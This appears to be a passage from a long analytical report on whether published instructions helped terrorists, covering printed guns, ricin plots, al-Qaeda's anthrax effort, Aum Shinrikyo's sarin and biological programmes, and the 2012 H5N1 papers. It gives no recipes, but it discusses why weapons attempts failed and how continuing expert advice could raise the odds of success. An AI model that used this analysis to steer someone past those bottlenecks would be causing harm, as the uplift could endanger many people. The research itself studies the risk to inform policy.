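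Four months later, in Hanau, another far-right gunman killed nine people and then his mother with factory-made guns that he owned legally. The comparison is imperfect because a locked door protected the people Balliet most wanted to kill, but it suggests how much reliability matters. A gun built from a published design may lack the years of testing behind a commercial one.

### When homemade guns worked

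In July 2022 Tetsuya Yamagami killed Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister of Japan, with a gun he had built himself. He reportedly told police that he had learned how from the internet, and he spent months building and testing weapons. His first shot missed Abe and his second was fatal. Japan has some of the strictest gun laws in the world, so he would have found it very difficult to buy a gun. The case is therefore stronger evidence that published instructions contributed to an attack than any case from a country where guns are easy to buy.

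The advantage of a homemade gun to an attacker is much less obvious in the United States. On 4 December 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a New York hotel. Police arrested Luigi Mangione in Pennsylvania five days later and said they had found a partly 3D-printed pistol and a printed silencer in his backpack. Prosecutors allege that he shot Thompson with that pistol.

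Mangione admitted the killing on 14 August 2026, when he pleaded guilty in federal court to two stalking charges. *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month* (Miller, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I shot Mr. Thompson in Manhattan, and he died." He faces up to life in prison, and as of early December 2026, his federal sentencing was scheduled for 18 December. A judge had postponed the trial in New York's separate murder case until at least 10 December, according to *Luigi Mangione's NYS trial postponed in the killing of United Healthcare CEO* (Fisher, 2026). Mangione's lawyers were asking the judge to dismiss that case, arguing that it would punish him twice for the same act.

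If the allegation about the gun is right, this killing was carried out with a working, partly printed weapon. That would not show that the published design made the killing possible, since an American adult without a serious criminal record can usually buy a better gun in a shop. A printed gun can let such a person avoid a background check and a serial number. This might help a killer stay unidentified, but not if he still has the gun when police arrest him.

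### Counting crimes with printed guns

There is no official count of people killed with printed guns. The closest American figures, from the federal firearms bureau, cover all "privately made firearms", meaning guns assembled without a serial number by someone other than a licensed manufacturer. Police recovered and submitted about 1,600 of these guns for tracing in 2017 and about 27,000 in 2023.

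The increase is real, but most of those guns probably came from kits of nearly finished parts, which buyers could assemble with modest skill, rather than from printers. Police also became better at recognising and reporting such weapons over the same years, and a recovered gun has not necessarily been fired at anyone. Everytown, which campaigns for gun control, collected figures on printed guns from 20 American cities, where recoveries rose from about 30 in 2020 to more than 300 in 2024. That growth is rapid but starts from a very low base, since American police recover hundreds of thousands of guns a year.

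Terrorism cases are fewer still. Rajan Basra of King's College London counted at least nine cases in Europe and Australia between 2019 and mid-2022 in which extremists made printed guns or tried to. Nearly all ended in arrest before any attack. Many more people have presumably downloaded the files and done nothing with them. The English judge who sentenced the neo-Nazi Declan Candiani cited a guide to making a metal gun, one of several extremist texts Candiani had downloaded, as evidence of his mindset (Judiciary of England and Wales, *R v Declan Candiani*, 2025).

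Myanmar's experience suggests that the low numbers in rich countries partly reflect a lack of need. After the army seized power in 2021, some resistance fighters used printed guns because they had few others, and many switched to factory-made weapons when they could capture or buy them. A published gun design seems to matter most to people who badly want a gun and have no better way to get one. There are few such people in the United States, but there could be more in Britain, Germany or Japan.

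### What these attackers had that other readers lack

The most obvious difference between lone attackers and nearly all other readers of weapons manuals is that the attackers want to kill. But many people who wanted to kill have failed, so intent cannot fully explain why some succeed.

Breivik had unusual resources and persistence. He could afford to rent a farm and not work, and he kept going for well over a year while recipes failed and his planned dates passed. His persistence may have mattered more than his money. He treated each problem as something to solve, while someone who expects a manual to work the first time will probably give up or get hurt when it doesn't.

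Copeland had much less money and needed less, because his bombs were small. He had patience and a room of his own. Privacy was important for both men. Breivik could not begin the main work until he had left his mother's home. A lack of privacy may be a bigger obstacle than the chemistry for people who share a flat or live with a worried family.

Copeland and Breivik were also willing to work alone. Ravndal found that Breivik never discussed his plans with anyone online, and thought the security services would probably not have reacted to his posts even if they had been watching. The would-be fighters in Ohio looked for a teacher, and the man they found was an FBI informant. Copeland and Breivik got what they needed from texts, so they had no teacher who could report them. Avoiding that risk may be the most important benefit they got from published instructions, and a list of the facts available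 in manuals does not capture it.

These traits are easy to overinterpret because they come from people chosen for having succeeded. Lewington also worked alone in a room with written plans, and nobody studies the patient, solitary men who spent two years on a bomb that never worked and then threw it away. A fair test would compare successful attackers with failed ones who had the same instructions. Without that comparison, the traits are only a sensible guess about what helps. Luck also mattered. Copeland's bombs could have gone off in his hands, and a different official might have followed up the tip about Breivik.

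### Would they have attacked anyway?

Attackers can switch weapons. If someone who cannot learn to build a bomb uses a knife instead, withholding the instructions changes the attack but does not prevent it.

| Attacker | Homemade weapon | Deaths from it | Most obvious alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Nail bombs | 3 | A knife or arson |
| Breivik | Car bomb | 8 | The guns he bought legally |
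| Balliet | Guns | 2 | The factory-made weapons he reportedly had |
| Yamagami | Gun | 1 | A knife |
| Mangione | Partly printed pistol, prosecutors allege | 1 | A gun from a shop |

Most of these men would probably have attacked somehow. Copeland believed it was his "destiny" to become famous and wanted to start a race war, and it's hard to imagine him giving up because he couldn't find instructions online. Breivik did not need the internet to buy a rifle. But Ravndal writes that "no one will ever know for sure" whether Breivik would have become a terrorist without it, since it also gave him a place to develop his views and withdraw from his friends.

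Even if every one of these attackers would have attacked anyway, the instructions could still have increased the number of deaths. In a hypothetical example, ten people have bomb instructions and each kills three people, for 30 deaths. Without the instructions, five give up and five attack with knives, killing one person each. The instructions then account for 25 of the 30 deaths, although half the attackers would have attacked without them. But if those five use legally bought rifles instead and kill ten people each, 50 people die, 20 more than with the instructions. The effect of the instructions therefore depends heavily on what other weapons the attackers can get.

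Published instructions probably made Copeland's attacks considerably worse. Britain had banned almost all handguns two years earlier, and a man with a knife would have struggled to maim so many people in three places and walk away each time. Instructions seem to have mattered less in Breivik's case, because without any manuals he would still have had the guns that killed nearly everyone who died on Utøya.

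The bomb may even have hindered Breivik. He first planned to carry out his shooting at a journalists' conference in early April 2011, but the bomb wasn't ready, and he missed both that date and a Labour Party meeting the following week. Without the bomb, he could have attacked months earlier with the same guns. On the other hand, the explosion drew attention and police to central Oslo just before he went to Utøya, which may have given him more time there. Nobody can say which effect was larger, so only the eight deaths in Oslo can be confidently attributed to the bomb.

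*Terrorist Target Selection* reports that Breivik considered more than 65 potential targets, made concrete plans for about a third of them and attacked two. Skills, money, weapons and gun laws were among the factors that shaped his choices. Someone this flexible would probably have changed the plan if no manual had been available.

Most attackers seem to choose simpler weapons from the start. Reimer and Redhead reviewed 106 attacks and foiled plots by lone attackers and small cells in Europe between 2015 and 2020. The main weapon was a knife or other blade in 40 percent of cases, a homemade bomb in 20 percent, a vehicle in 12 percent and a firearm in 12 percent. Bomb instructions were easy to find throughout those years, and some plotters could buy the materials openly, so the preference for knives suggests that a bomb was still too much work, or too likely to fail, for most people who wanted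 to attack. If bombs became markedly easier to build, some people who would have used a knife could use a bomb instead.

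## Published poison recipes

Underground publishers sold poison recipes alongside their bomb manuals, and ricin was a favourite. A very small dose can kill, and the raw material is cheap and legal because ricin occurs in the seeds of a plant that farmers grow for oil. A lack of fissile material would have stopped small groups from building a hydrogen bomb whatever they read, but people who wanted ricin have had both instructions and materials for decades, and many have tried. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, cites an Indian assessment that counts more than 40 ricin plots and incidents. None caused mass casualties, and the ricin in the six cases below is not known to have hurt anyone.

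| Case | Instructions | Ricin produced | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota Patriots Council, early 1990s | A mail-order pamphlet | A small, crude amount | FBI arrests |
| Thomas Lavy, 1993 | Mail-order books, found in his cabin | He was carrying a large amount | A border search, then suicide before trial |
| London, 2003 | A recipe copied from the internet | None | A police raid |
| Cologne, 2018 | An online video and a remote adviser | Less than a tenth of a gram | A tip from British intelligence |
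| Southport, 2024 | An al-Qaeda manual, found among his files | Some | His arrest for a knife attack |
| Gujarat, 2025 | Not publicly known | Unclear: he was reportedly making large quantities, and police seized raw material | An intelligence tip |

The most famous ricin killing did not rely on published recipes. Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian dissident, died in 1978 after an attacker used a specially built weapon on him in a London street. Peter Bergen, in CTC Sentinel (2026), attributes the murder to the KGB or an allied intelligence service.

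### The American cases

Four members of the Patriots Council, a tax-protest group, used a pamphlet to make some ricin. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that they were still choosing between tax officials, US marshals and local sheriffs as victims when the FBI arrested them. One man's wife had already taken the material to a sheriff.

Lavy's case is harder to interpret. Canadian officials found him at the border with ricin, four guns and $89,000 in cash, and sent him back because of the cash. He died before a court could establish what he wanted the poison for, or whether he had made it from his books. The Justice Department wrote that he had enough to kill more than 32,000 people "if administered in individual doses". That figure assumes every victim would receive a separate lethal dose with none wasted, so it is nearly meaningless as an estimate of how many people he could have killed.

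### The London plot without ricin

In January 2003 British police raided a flat in Wood Green, north London, and officials wrongly announced that police had found ricin there. According to *The role of the media in the terror plot that never was* (2011), a preliminary test had suggested that one item might carry traces of ricin, but the government laboratory at Porton Down ruled this out within two days, before the story reached the headlines. A laboratory employee had passed on the wrong result.

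The main suspect, Kamel Bourgass, had a recipe and some seeds. JURIST's *Al Qaeda suspect convicted in UK poison plot* (2005) reported that a jury convicted him in 2005 of conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons or explosives, but not of conspiracy to murder, and that four other men were cleared. The only person who died was Stephen Oake, a detective whom Bourgass stabbed while resisting arrest in Manchester.

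The recipe Bourgass had copied out in Arabic was a version of one in an American underground book. Much of the press coverage instead connected the plot to an "al-Qaeda manual", but Duncan Campbell, an expert witness, found that the manual's ricin recipe was a direct translation from the same kind of source, a book published in 1988. In *Scare stories about terrorist threat blown away*, Campbell wrote that Bourgass "was an Islamist yobbo on his own."

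A prosecutor told the court that these were "no playtime recipes". Porton Down's scientists had tried the ricin recipe, and even they made only enough to kill one person at most, under the most favourable conditions. It would have had no effect if used as the plotters were supposed to have intended. Bourgass's other recipes worked even less well. The text had passed from an American publisher to a London flat without anyone noticing that it hardly worked, and readers without training in chemistry had no way to tell.

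### Cologne and later plots

Sief Allah H., a Tunisian supporter of Islamic State, was apparently the first jihadist in the West to make ricin successfully. Florian Flade, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in 2018, reports that he was probably following a video that a jihadist group had posted two years earlier. But his success can't be attributed to the video alone, because prosecutors said that a contact on Telegram also advised him on making the poison, and that another sent him information about explosives.

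A German security official called the man's ricin potentially lethal. The man and his wife had bought a hamster to test it on, but police found the hamster alive. Investigators attributed its survival to the way he had done the test.

British intelligence noticed H.'s online purchases and warned Germany, whose police watched him around the clock before arresting him. In March 2020 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for producing a biological weapon and planning an attack (Taipei Times, 2020). *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of 'More Sophisticated' IS-inspired Attacks* (Jokinen, 2018) reported that a state interior minister had claimed the plot could have become "the biggest terrorist-attack Europe has witnessed". Nothing published about H.'s small quantity of poison suggests that he could have killed more people than the 2004 Madrid train bombers, who killed about 190.

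Other plots ended earlier. In May 2018 French police arrested two Egyptian brothers in Paris who allegedly had the same video. In January 2023 German police arrested two brothers in Castrop-Rauxel, and reportedly found no poison. The younger one was already serving a sentence for attempted murder after drunkenly throwing a heavy branch from a motorway bridge onto a car, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Ricin's Round Two*. The Gujarat suspect, Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed, was more worrying because he was a trained doctor. Indian investigators said he had been in contact with an operative linked to Islamic State's Afghan branch, according to MP-IDSA's *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India*. Police stopped his car in November 2025 and found guns and the raw material.

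The Southport case reveals the most about which weapons attackers choose. In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, killed three girls with a kitchen knife at a children's dance class in the north of England. At his home, police then found ricin he had made before the attack and a copy of what was apparently the same "al-Qaeda manual" that had featured in coverage of the London case.

### How good the manuals were

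Most specialists who have examined jihadist poison manuals consider them poor. In 2009, René Pita, a Spanish chemical-defence specialist, and Rohan Gunaratna, a terrorism researcher, judged in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* that the manuals available online barely covered biological agents. They called the procedures for toxins, mainly ricin and botulinum toxin, "useless". The Cologne case suggests that the word is too strong for some later material, at least when the reader can ask someone for help.

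In *Does Intent Equal Capability?* (2005), Salama and Hansell complained that most studies of al-Qaeda and weapons of mass destruction focused on the group's desire for the weapons and how deadly they might be, while few examined whether its instructions were any good. They found that most allegations about al-Qaeda and these weapons were uncorroborated. Most reports on chemical agents indicated that the group had researched production but had not managed to make a weapon. Salama and Hansell thought al-Qaeda was more likely to keep attacking with conventional weapons, but they found the amount of technical information in circulation disconcerting.

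Stenersen, who found explosives courses marginal but improving, worked with Norwegian defence scientists on the most useful study, which assessed the quality and effectiveness of the recipes on jihadist forums. Jihadica's *New Study of Jihadi WMD Chatter* (2009) reports that the results are exempt from public disclosure. This is understandable, since identifying a recipe's mistakes would help readers correct them. But outsiders should be a little wary of the reassuring assessments they can read, because a researcher who found that a recipe worked would have had an even better reason not to publish.

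### Why so little harm

Bergen writes that ricin weapons in terrorists' hands were "almost invariably duds", but also that the militants in London, Cologne and Gujarat never deployed one. Those three cases are poor evidence for his first claim, because they don't show whether the weapons would have failed if used.

Early arrests therefore make the record much less informative than a count of 40 incidents suggests. If all 40 had been complete attempts with the same chance of causing mass deaths, that chance could be as high as 7 percent and all 40 would still fail about one time in twenty. If only five were complete attempts, the chance could be as high as 45 percent by the same standard. A few people did complete their attempts, such as the Texas actress who mailed ricin to President Obama in 2013, but they targeted individuals.

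Luck was not the only reason for H.'s early arrest. The materials barrier was low in the sense that he could buy what he wanted, but his purchases led to his detection. He also needed advice, which meant messaging other people.

Faulty instructions explain the London case well, but not Cologne or Southport, where people did make ricin. They probably matter less now than they did in 2003.

The limits of the poison explain more. Ricin does not pass from one person to another and is hard to spread, so the number of victims depends on how many people the attacker can reach with a dose. Toxicologists know this independently of any plot, which makes it better evidence than the attack record. Even with a perfect recipe, an attacker would have a weapon better suited to killing one person than a crowd, and a knife can do the same. This would explain Rudakubana's choice, as well as the general preference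 for cheap and reliable methods that Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin describe in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center. They think the difficulty of making and deploying chemical, biological and radiological weapons largely explains why attackers have used them so rarely.

Knowledge still mattered here, even though the recipes were public and little came of them. Bergen also writes that ricin can kill only when people with "real chemical weapons expertise" deploy it. Much of that expertise is tacit knowledge. The pamphlets covered the easier part of the problem, sometimes badly, and left out the harder part. The ricin record therefore shows that a partial recipe adds little danger when the poison is a poor mass weapon, but not what would happen if complete and correct help became available for a better one.

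### The memo about Western warnings

Many people have tried to make ricin even though it is a poor weapon, and its fame may partly explain why. Plotters hear about weapons from the same news reports and official warnings as everyone else, and al-Qaeda's own files contain evidence that this publicity can affect what a group attempts.

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who became Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, about biological and chemical weapons. The message was on a computer that a journalist later bought in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that, for all the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, he explained, by warning again and again that such weapons were simple to make from materials that were easy to get.

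Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Searchers in Afghanistan allegedly found a photograph of the broadcast.

Other accounts of al-Qaeda's motives are compatible with the memo. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, believed that the group became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, argues in a Belfer Center report that al-Qaeda probably meant anthrax to achieve the effect of a nuclear bomb in case it could not get one. Al-Qaeda had tried to buy uranium years before Cohen's broadcast, so it already wanted to kill on a huge scale, but it may have learned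 from Western warnings that biology was a promising and easy way to do so.

Zawahiri and Atef started al-Qaeda's programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 and a reading list of Western books and journal articles. Zawahiri saw that reading would not be enough, and wrote that finding a specialist was the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way". The Pakistani microbiologist they recruited could not get a dangerous strain of anthrax. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree, and the group had to abandon his laboratory when American forces attacked Afghanistan in 2001. Dass, a researcher in Singapore, blames al-Qaeda's and Islamic State's failures with such weapons mainly on a lack of technical ability and the difficulty of getting materials. Getting materials is hardly a problem for ricin, but it was central to the anthrax programme.

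Cohen lured al-Qaeda into a project that failed, but this was not clearly a benefit, because the project cost the group very little, at least at first, and a better-funded group with a luckier recruit might have got much further. Censors could not have prevented the effect by removing recipes, because Cohen gave none. He suggested an idea, as the magazines that proposed truck attacks did, but his audience still had to find out how to carry it out.

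One memo cannot show how often this happens, and no plotter is known to have said that he chose ricin because of a headline. But officials could lower the risk with little effort. Zawahiri was attracted by the claim that these weapons were simple to make, which was the least accurate part of the warnings. Governments sometimes have to warn the public to fund vaccines and laboratories, but they can also say how often past attempts have failed.

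## Aum Shinrikyo and the open scientific literature

Al-Qaeda's leaders concluded from Western warnings that biological weapons were worth pursuing. Shoko Asahara, who led the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, came to distrust such warnings after his followers had repeatedly failed to kill anyone with biological weapons. He decided that Americans had exaggerated the threat to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, doubts that the US government planned such a deception, but agrees that successful bioterrorism is harder than people often suggest.

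Aum is the closest the attack record has to a test of whether published science is enough. It began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Most officials and experts interviewed for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Staff Statement* (1995) put its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, largely in Russia. Unlike the typical ricin plotter, who had a recipe and a rented flat, Aum had millions of dollars for weapons, about two dozen properties in Japan, followers with graduate training in science, and the same access to journals and textbooks as any university laboratory. Its leaders also wanted to kill large numbers of people and kept trying for five years.

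The most detailed account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Starting in 2008, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed senior Aum members in a Tokyo prison. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people, and apparently nobody had questioned members in detail about the biological ones. The members were recalling events from about fifteen years earlier, and several had been sentenced to death, so their accounts call for some caution. Bleek worked on the early stages of the same research, so his agreement with its findings is not independent confirmation.

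### The biological programme

In February 1990 Asahara and his followers ran for parliament and won almost no votes. He then turned to mass killing. That spring the sect brewed what it hoped was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, among other places. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The leaders had good reason to expect this, because the liquid had not harmed the mice they tested it on. One member fell into a tank of it, nearly drowned and showed no signs of poisoning.

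Police arrested three leaders that autumn over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect took this as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities. It resumed this work in 1992, the year members travelled to Congo in search of the Ebola virus, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. In 1993 it sprayed what it hoped was anthrax, first from the roof of its own building in a residential part of Tokyo and later from a truck. Neighbours complained about the smell. Some birds and pets may have died, but no person is known to have been harmed, not even the members who accidentally inhaled the material. A second attempt with botulinum toxin that year also failed.

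The sect's nuclear plans also failed. It bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium there, but never came close to having the industry needed to turn uranium into a bomb.

### The chemical programme

Aum Shinrikyo first made sarin, a nerve agent, in 1993. Its chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, learned how to make it mainly from published work, according to Danzig and colleagues. Yoshihiro Inoue, the sect's intelligence chief, testified that it had also bought production designs from a Russian official, who denied this. Even if Inoue was right, published chemistry seems to have given Tsuchiya most of the knowledge he needed.

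Aum probably relied on the open literature to make sarin. Chemists at the German company IG Farben discovered sarin in 1938 while looking for pesticides, and a young man working in secret for a sect would have been very unlikely to rediscover it on his own.

The first attempts to use sarin failed. In late 1993 members twice tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group, and the second time they poisoned one of their own. On 27 June 1994 they released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, targeting judges hearing a case against the sect. The wind shifted and the judges survived, but eight other people died, the last of them in 2008 after fourteen years in a coma. More than 500 were harmed, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Aum Shinrikyo and weapons of mass destruction*. In December 1994 members murdered a man in Osaka with VX, a more toxic nerve agent.

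On 20 March 1995, Aum Shinrikyo members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains converging on the government district. Japan's Ministry of Justice counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. Tokyo Weekender's *On This Day in Japan* gives 14 dead, including a victim who died of her injuries in 2020, and more than 6,000 injured.

These attacks fell far short of what the sect wanted. Asahara had prophesied an apocalypse and came to believe that his followers should hasten it. The Tokyo District Court, which sentenced him to death in 2004, found that he had wanted to rule Japan. It also convicted him of preparing for murder by building a sarin factory meant to produce the agent by the tonne. An accident shut the factory down in the summer of 1994, and it never reached full production. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who helped make the sarin, thought full production had still been a few years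 away.

The subway attack also had the narrower aim of disrupting a police raid that Asahara knew was planned for 22 March, but the raid went ahead on schedule. Police arrested more than 200 members over the following months, and Japan executed Asahara and twelve others in 2018. The London bombers of 7 July 2005 killed four times as many people as Aum killed on the trains, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

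### Where the attempts broke down

| Failure | Most likely cause | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin, 1990 and 1993 | The sect never had a usable culture of the right bacterium | Materials, tacit knowledge |
| Anthrax, 1993 | It had only a harmless strain, used in vaccines | Materials |
| Spraying from roofs and trucks | The sprayers worked badly and crews misjudged the wind | Tacit knowledge |
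| Pressing on after failed tests | Leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara | Organisation |
| The sarin factory | Inexperienced engineers had an accident | Tacit knowledge |
| Low death toll on the subway | The sect made the sarin in a hurry before the expected raid | Haste |

These are best guesses, since several things went wrong at once in most attempts. Explicit knowledge does not appear in the last column. Danzig and colleagues found that literature and money were plentiful, and there is no clear case in which the sect failed because nobody had published what it needed. Its anthrax plan shows how little the literature could help. Members reportedly knew their strain was harmless and hoped to make it lethal by genetic engineering. They may have got the idea from published research, but Bleek thinks the work was almost certainly beyond them.

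The sect lacked some materials partly because of its own choices. Police were not watching its purchases, but its leaders decided not to order dangerous bacteria from a legitimate collection because they feared that police could trace the order after an attack.

Aum's chemical programme went better than its biological one for several reasons, which are hard to separate. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig told an audience that a properly trained chemist can "follow the recipe", while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The equipment and ingredients for sarin were also on the open market. Tsuchiya, who ran the chemical programme, was a chemist, but Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained as a virologist and had little practical experience with bacteria. Aum's record therefore cannot show how much of the difference came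 from biology being harder and how much came from Endo being poorly suited to his role.

Danzig and colleagues think biology is harder than chemistry. Their rule of thumb is that conventional bomb-makers need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum's biologists worked on and off for more than three years without success, so the rule probably describes competent people who already have what they need.

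### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, writes that biological weapons programmes rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. She argues that the main obstacle is knowledge, much of it tacit. Living organisms behave differently from one laboratory to the next, and scientists learn to manage them by working beside people who already can. The Soviet Union needed years to get a new plant to produce an anthrax weapon that another Soviet facility had already developed, although the plant had the documents and some of the original staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi found much the same when they studied countries copying nuclear weapons.

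She also argues that management matters, because tacit knowledge spreads only if specialists stay in one place, talk freely and admit what went wrong. Secrecy hinders this by keeping teams apart and preventing them from asking outsiders for help. A badly run programme can therefore get little from the skilled people it employs.

Aum fits this explanation well. The people running the weapons programmes were also Asahara's closest disciples, who competed for his approval and overstated their progress to him. About a dozen of them carried out the crimes themselves, including driving the trucks, and by then they were too deeply implicated to leave easily. Danzig and colleagues found that second opinions were hard to get. In a normal laboratory, somebody would probably have stopped the work when the mice stayed healthy. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, similarly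 thought that such an organisation was badly suited to sound scientific judgement.

Asahara's whims further hampered the sect's work. It also looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and machines for causing earthquakes, and it moved on quickly when a project became difficult.

It's harder to say how much of the biological programme's failure poor management explains. The same leaders, flattery and secrecy surrounded the chemical programme, which produced a working nerve agent. Poor management alone cannot explain the difference, although it may matter more in biology, where success depends more on shared experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's other cases were state programmes aiming for reliable military weapons, whereas a sect that wanted only to start a panic could have settled for much less.

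### Whether the sect came close

Danzig and colleagues draw a more worrying conclusion from the same history. "Aum found paths to WMD," they write, and they expect other terrorists to do the same. In Fox News' *Study*, Danzig compares such groups to people playing Russian roulette, who can fire one empty chamber after another "and then one of the chambers turns out to be loaded." Aum made sarin even though its members also fell into vats and sprayed harmless slurry over their neighbours.

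There is a strong case that Aum came close with its chemical weapons. In *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo*, Chevrier recalls doubting at first that the subway attack involved nerve gas, because so few people had died. She later learned that the sarin was diluted, of poor quality and badly dispersed. The sect had made better sarin before, and if it had not feared a raid that week, it could have taken more time and would probably have killed many more people. A few competent engineers might also have got the factory running. The sect had bought equipment easily but knew it lacked experienced engineers. It tried to recruit chemical-weapons engineers in Russia in autumn 1994, but none came.

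A bacteriologist could have told Endo in an afternoon that his cultures for the sect's biological weapons were worthless, but Bleek doubts that this would have been enough. He calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that removing one cause would have left others sufficient to produce it. Even if the sect had obtained a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, members would almost certainly have infected themselves, and their crude sprayers would have reached few other people.

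This is a good argument against the value of a single tip, but a weaker one against the value of continuing advice, which could greatly help a group that is failing at every step. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a biological attack has four steps and the sect has a 0.2 chance of passing each. If the chances multiply, its overall chance is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. Advice that raises the chance at one step to 0.8 improves this only to about one in 160, while advice that raises it to 0.6 at all four steps improves it to about one in eight.

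The main disagreement is over whether anyone could have given Aum that sort of help remotely. If the missing skill was mostly manual, remote advice would have raised the four chances only slightly. If Endo mainly needed someone to spot his mistakes and tell him what to try next, it could have raised them a lot. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the first view and uses it to question the claim that AI can supply expert advice, since she thinks new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve, according to George Mason University (2024). Aum's leaders might also have ignored an honest adviser, as they had already ignored the evidence from the mice.

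### What one group can establish

Aum showed that a private group can make a nerve agent largely from published science and kill people with it. It also showed that money, intent, trained scientists and open literature are not always enough to make a biological weapon.

The Aum case cannot show how likely the next group is to succeed. By the standard applied earlier to the ricin plots, a single failure is compatible with any chance of success up to 95 percent. Aum attempted many biological attacks, but they do not count as separate trials because the same few people used much the same worthless material. A group with one good bacteriologist might have had quite different odds. Danzig and colleagues describe both the sect and its setting as unusual.

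*CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of the literature on unconventional terrorism, observes that people on both sides of the debate use the Aum case. Rosenau concluded that mass-casualty bioterrorism is considerably more demanding than many had assumed. Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, concluded that making chemical and biological agents is not beyond non-state groups. Both conclusions can be true, because making some of an agent is much easier than killing thousands of people with it. In the years after the subway attack, several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. When *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those predictions, about 25 years after Aum was active, no terrorist group had killed on that scale with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

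### Five years with little police attention

Aum had time to work, which few later groups have had. Danzig's team, quoted by CNAS, called the Japanese police's pursuit of the sect "remarkably lax". In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who represented families opposed to the sect, along with his wife and baby son, and police did not solve the case until 1995. Officers collected samples after the neighbours' complaints in 1993, but nobody tested them for anthrax until after the subway attack. After Matsumoto, police spent months suspecting a local man whose wife was one of the victims. Officials were wary of interfering with a registered religious organisation, and police forces in different prefectures shared information poorly.

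Even this policing held the sect back more than it seemed to at the time. The 1990 arrests were unrelated to weapons, but they led the sect to shut down its laboratories for more than a year. The raid expected in March 1995 prompted the subway attack but also spoiled the sarin, so police pressure may have both brought the attack forward and saved many of the passengers.

Later plotters had much less freedom. Security services were watching the Cologne ricin maker and Najibullah Zazi before either could attack, and al-Qaeda's anthrax project, which had the Taliban's protection, lasted only until the American invasion. None of them had years to fail, find out why and try again, which is how people without a teacher acquire tacit knowledge. Danzig and colleagues write that "terrorists need time," and a group under surveillance gets little of it. Early arrests probably explain some of what looks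 like a knowledge barrier in the later record.

Danzig and colleagues think that police today would be more likely to notice a sarin factory as large as Aum's. That is reassuring about groups that need a factory, but Danzig also warned that smaller chemical equipment and synthetic biology were making it easier for small groups to produce chemical and biological weapons. A small laboratory would also draw far fewer complaints from neighbours.

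## The 2012 H5N1 transmissibility papers

Aum Shinrikyo's biologists could read the published research, but they never had a dangerous microbe or the skill to grow one. In 2011, two leading flu laboratories had both. They altered the deadly H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between mammals, and wanted to publish their work in full. The US government asked them to leave out the details, and scientists argued for months about who might misuse the information.

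### What the two teams found

H5N1 is a flu virus that mainly infects birds. People sometimes catch it from poultry but rarely pass it on. *The Risks and Benefits of Mutant Flu Studies* (Yong, 2012) reports that it had infected about 600 people since 2003 and killed 59 percent of them, although the true death rate was probably lower because mild cases often go unrecorded.

Nobody knew whether H5N1, mainly a danger to poultry and the people who handle them, could become able to spread between mammals and so might one day cause a pandemic. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied the question separately, both with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used ferrets because flu affects ferrets much as it affects people. Each team produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets.

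Neither team showed that its virus could spread between people, which nobody could ethically test. Kawaoka's virus killed none of the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it.

It was much less clear how dangerous Fouchier's virus was, partly because his own account changed. *Science versus Spin* (2012), by the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, traces the changes. In September 2011 journalists quoted Fouchier as saying the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, and one reported that it killed ferrets that caught it through the air. In November he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." But in February 2012, with publication in doubt, he told a panel that the virus seemed to spread poorly and that no ferret infected through the air had become severely ill. Fouchier blamed the press for the confusion and said his original manuscript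 had been clear, but Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the US advisory board that had read it, said the new account was "not what was in the paper."

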